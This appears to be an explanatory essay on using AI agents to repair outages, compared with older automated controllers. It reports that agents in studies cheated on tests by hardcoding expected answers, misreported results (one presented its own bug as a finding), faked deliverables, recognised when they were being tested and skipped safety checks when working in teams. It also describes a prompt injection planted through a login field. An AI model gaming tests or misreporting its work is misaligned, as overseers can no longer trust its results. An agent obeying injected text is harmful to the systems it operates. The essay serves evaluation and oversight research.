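*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of demonstration applications, including an online shop made up of 20 services. If an agent could only restart each service, change its capacity or roll it back, it would have 60 possible first steps and 60<sup>3</sup> = 216,000 possible three-step plans. The agents could also change settings and write code, so their possible actions were practically endless and nobody could check them all in advance.

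Engineers can see within minutes whether a service has recovered, but the outage might have ended without the agent. Tian and colleagues account for this by rerunning the same faults with no agent, which a company cannot do with a real outage. A recovery also does not show that the agent understood the fault. In the tests reported in *SREGym* (2026), agents restored the system after 68 to 89% of correct diagnoses and 22 to 62% of wrong ones. Some agents that misdiagnosed the fault matched a familiar symptom to a remedy that happened to work, and others kept trying remedies until one worked.

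A database can usually remove a bad index and work as it did before. When an agent undoes a failed repair, the outage is still there, so an engineer usually has to take over partway through. Tan draws a warning from self-driving cars, where drivers paid less attention as the automation improved and then had to take control at the hardest moment. Handing control back proved so awkward that designing cars to reach a safe state on their own became more practical. Some online services have an equivalent, such as sending customers to a second data center, but it works only if the fault has not spread there.

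An agent could stop an alert about an overloaded queue by permanently deleting everything in it, including customers' orders. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) was designed to catch shortcuts like this. It set 20 repair tasks in three workplace and business applications and gave agents an hour for each task. An attempt passed only if the application worked under fresh traffic, the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the fault, the protected data was intact, and the agent had stayed within its permitted scope.

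The best agent passed 64.3% of the time. The tasks targeted known weaknesses of leading models, so agents would probably do better on routine faults. Azure's service reverted about 11% of its indexes, but a harmful index slows some queries for a few hours, while a failed repair can prolong an outage. Fu and colleagues cite a test on live databases in which administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults and the best automated method repaired 17.9%.

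Overlapping faults make the job even harder. Tian and colleagues introduced about sixty faults in an hour, with around six active at once, and between 39 and 76% of alerts fitted more than one fault. Grouping a fault's alerts, locating its cause and repairing it each counted for a third of the score. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and agents almost never finished a repair in time. But the schedule was deliberately harsher than a normal hour. Each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes and agents got a turn every two minutes, so they had roughly two to six chances to fix it.

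### Cheating that spreads

Any optimizer can exploit a flawed score. AlphaChip's layouts sometimes scored better than a human expert's but produced a worse chip. Its policy could only place blocks, whereas an agent that writes and runs code may be able to edit the test or write code that detects when it is being tested.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions told agents not to write code for specific tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer for that test's input.

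When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one added sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents who could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

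Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record cheated themselves. Warnings worked better when they came early. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was labelled as accepted, the share who cheated rose to 30% when the honest agents stayed silent and to 12% when they posted warnings. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record might also help, but Vaid has not tested this.

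These rates do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every task contained an impossible test and one model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounted for 80% of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Still, agents picked up cheating by reading each other's work, which has no close parallel among controllers. Two copies of a cooling controller may share a fault, but one cannot acquire it from the other in this way.

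Agents can also make poor work look good without touching a test. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a design project in which GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom and made the accompanying picture with an image generator. A rising score can also hide questionable behavior. The forum post *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a team of research agents whose score climbed steadily, although one of them had stopped its own work to copy a competitor's.

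Some models can tell when someone is testing them. Fu and colleagues cite a measurement implying that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one test and one real task, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence if the agent might behave differently elsewhere. A fixed cooling policy, by contrast, reacts to a replayed temperature reading exactly as it would to a live one.

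### Teams that leave the checking to others

An operator who has tested one agent can't assume that a team of them will be as careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. One task was to write software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

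Nobody could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents therefore had to either miss cases or exceed the budget. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than single agents did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

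Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, notice the missed cases, or fix them. Accounting for these three behaviors reduced the estimated gap in the sepsis task from 24 points to 4 across the five models. The behaviors plausibly explain the gap, but this is uncertain because an AI model identified them from transcripts and the link was weaker in the news task.

Having the agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification. Google's engineers had similarly decided in advance which parts of the cooling system would check each action. An agent that divides up the work as it goes may not assign the final check to anyone.

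### Text that gives instructions

Unlike the controllers in this record, AI agents are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that the agent reads. A false temperature reading can mislead a cooling controller, but it cannot make the controller open a firewall. An attacker could target an agent by typing instructions into the user-name box of a login page, because the server would copy them into a log of failed logins that the agent later reads. Fixed limits on the agent's permissions would still hold, because they do not depend on how it interprets the text.

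Tan points out that an attacker could also design a workload that leads a code-writing agent to produce a bad rule or do an unnecessary rewrite. If the agent can release its own code, the bad rule goes straight into service.

### When the model changes

An agent's track record may describe a model that the company no longer uses. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, grading them by the standards the group applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Less than four weeks later, *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed their successors.

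Hong (2026) tested those successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index of ability. If the two rounds of tests are comparable, only one of the upgrades improved the score, by a large margin. An operator would have to repeat its own tests to find out whether an upgrade helped.

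Real outages are too rare to provide those tests. If a company has 20 serious outages a year and its agent repairs 13, the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 82%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 350 outages, or more than 17 years. Tests with artificial faults are much faster. Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 attempts, and an operator could repeat a smaller set for each new model, but the faults would have to resemble the company's real ones.

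Agents may also learn less over a long deployment than a controller such as BCOOLER, which retrained daily. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence so far that models improve when they play the same complex board game repeatedly. An agent can still keep notes on past outages, which may help with a fault it has seen before.

### What agents can do that controllers cannot

A controller can respond only to what its designers let it measure. No congestion controller could have traced Meta's database timeouts to a missing packet label, because the cause was not among its inputs. An agent can read the source code, compare recent changes and query the logs. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes agents that weigh several possible causes, choose the next query to distinguish between them, and draft a proposal with evidence, required approvals and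 a rollback plan. Repairing 64.3% of the faults in Fu and colleagues' study is a considerable achievement by this standard, since none of the learned controllers could have attempted these repairs.

Agents can also supply some of the conditions that a task lacks. Before changing a setting, an agent can write a test of the result and a script that restores the old value, then submit both for review. It can help explain a change afterward. When Azure's service removed the harmful index from the reporting database, an agent could have searched for the cause, as the consultants did, and attached the result.

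An agent can object to how people judge its work. In all 84 cases in which Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat by a teammate that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. AlphaChip's policy had no way to report that its cost formula ignored timing.

These abilities are improving quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. It handed over one well-defined task whose results people could easily check, much as other companies had done with controllers.

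### Is an agent's explanation as good as a readable rule?

An agent's explanation is weaker evidence of how it will behave than a readable rule, because the explanation doesn't determine what the agent does next and may not match it. Engineers who read Facebook's three-number video rule knew exactly how it would behave, because the rule was the program that chose the bitrate.

An agent's explanation may also lack support. Fu and colleagues cite one test in which agents named the right cause of a failure 76% of the time but fully backed it with evidence only 38% of the time. In another test they cite, the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. Hong and colleagues describe an experiment where GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing,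 and someone who read only the report could easily have believed it.

An accurate explanation may not lead to the right action. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents reviewed their own work and found many of the problems that experts later raised, but added caveats instead of fixing them. Fu and colleagues cite a finding that 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed outages still received an invalid repair.

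Agents can also be biased toward their own work when they check it. In Epoch AI's November tests, Hong reports, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, and models preferred their own output to better human work. Azure's index service avoids this bias by relying on measurements.

An agent's explanations are still useful because engineers can test them. If an agent blames an outage on a memory leak in Tuesday's release, an engineer can check whether memory use climbed after that release. Few of the controllers gave operators anything that specific to check.

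For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a readable rule is the change itself. If an agent writes a repair script and the company runs exactly that script, engineers can read beforehand what it will do. Tan wants each AI-written code change to come with a record that it passed its checks and the evidence that prompted it. Engineers can review all of this without trusting the agent's account of its reasons. But during an outage, an agent often chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete script to review in advance.
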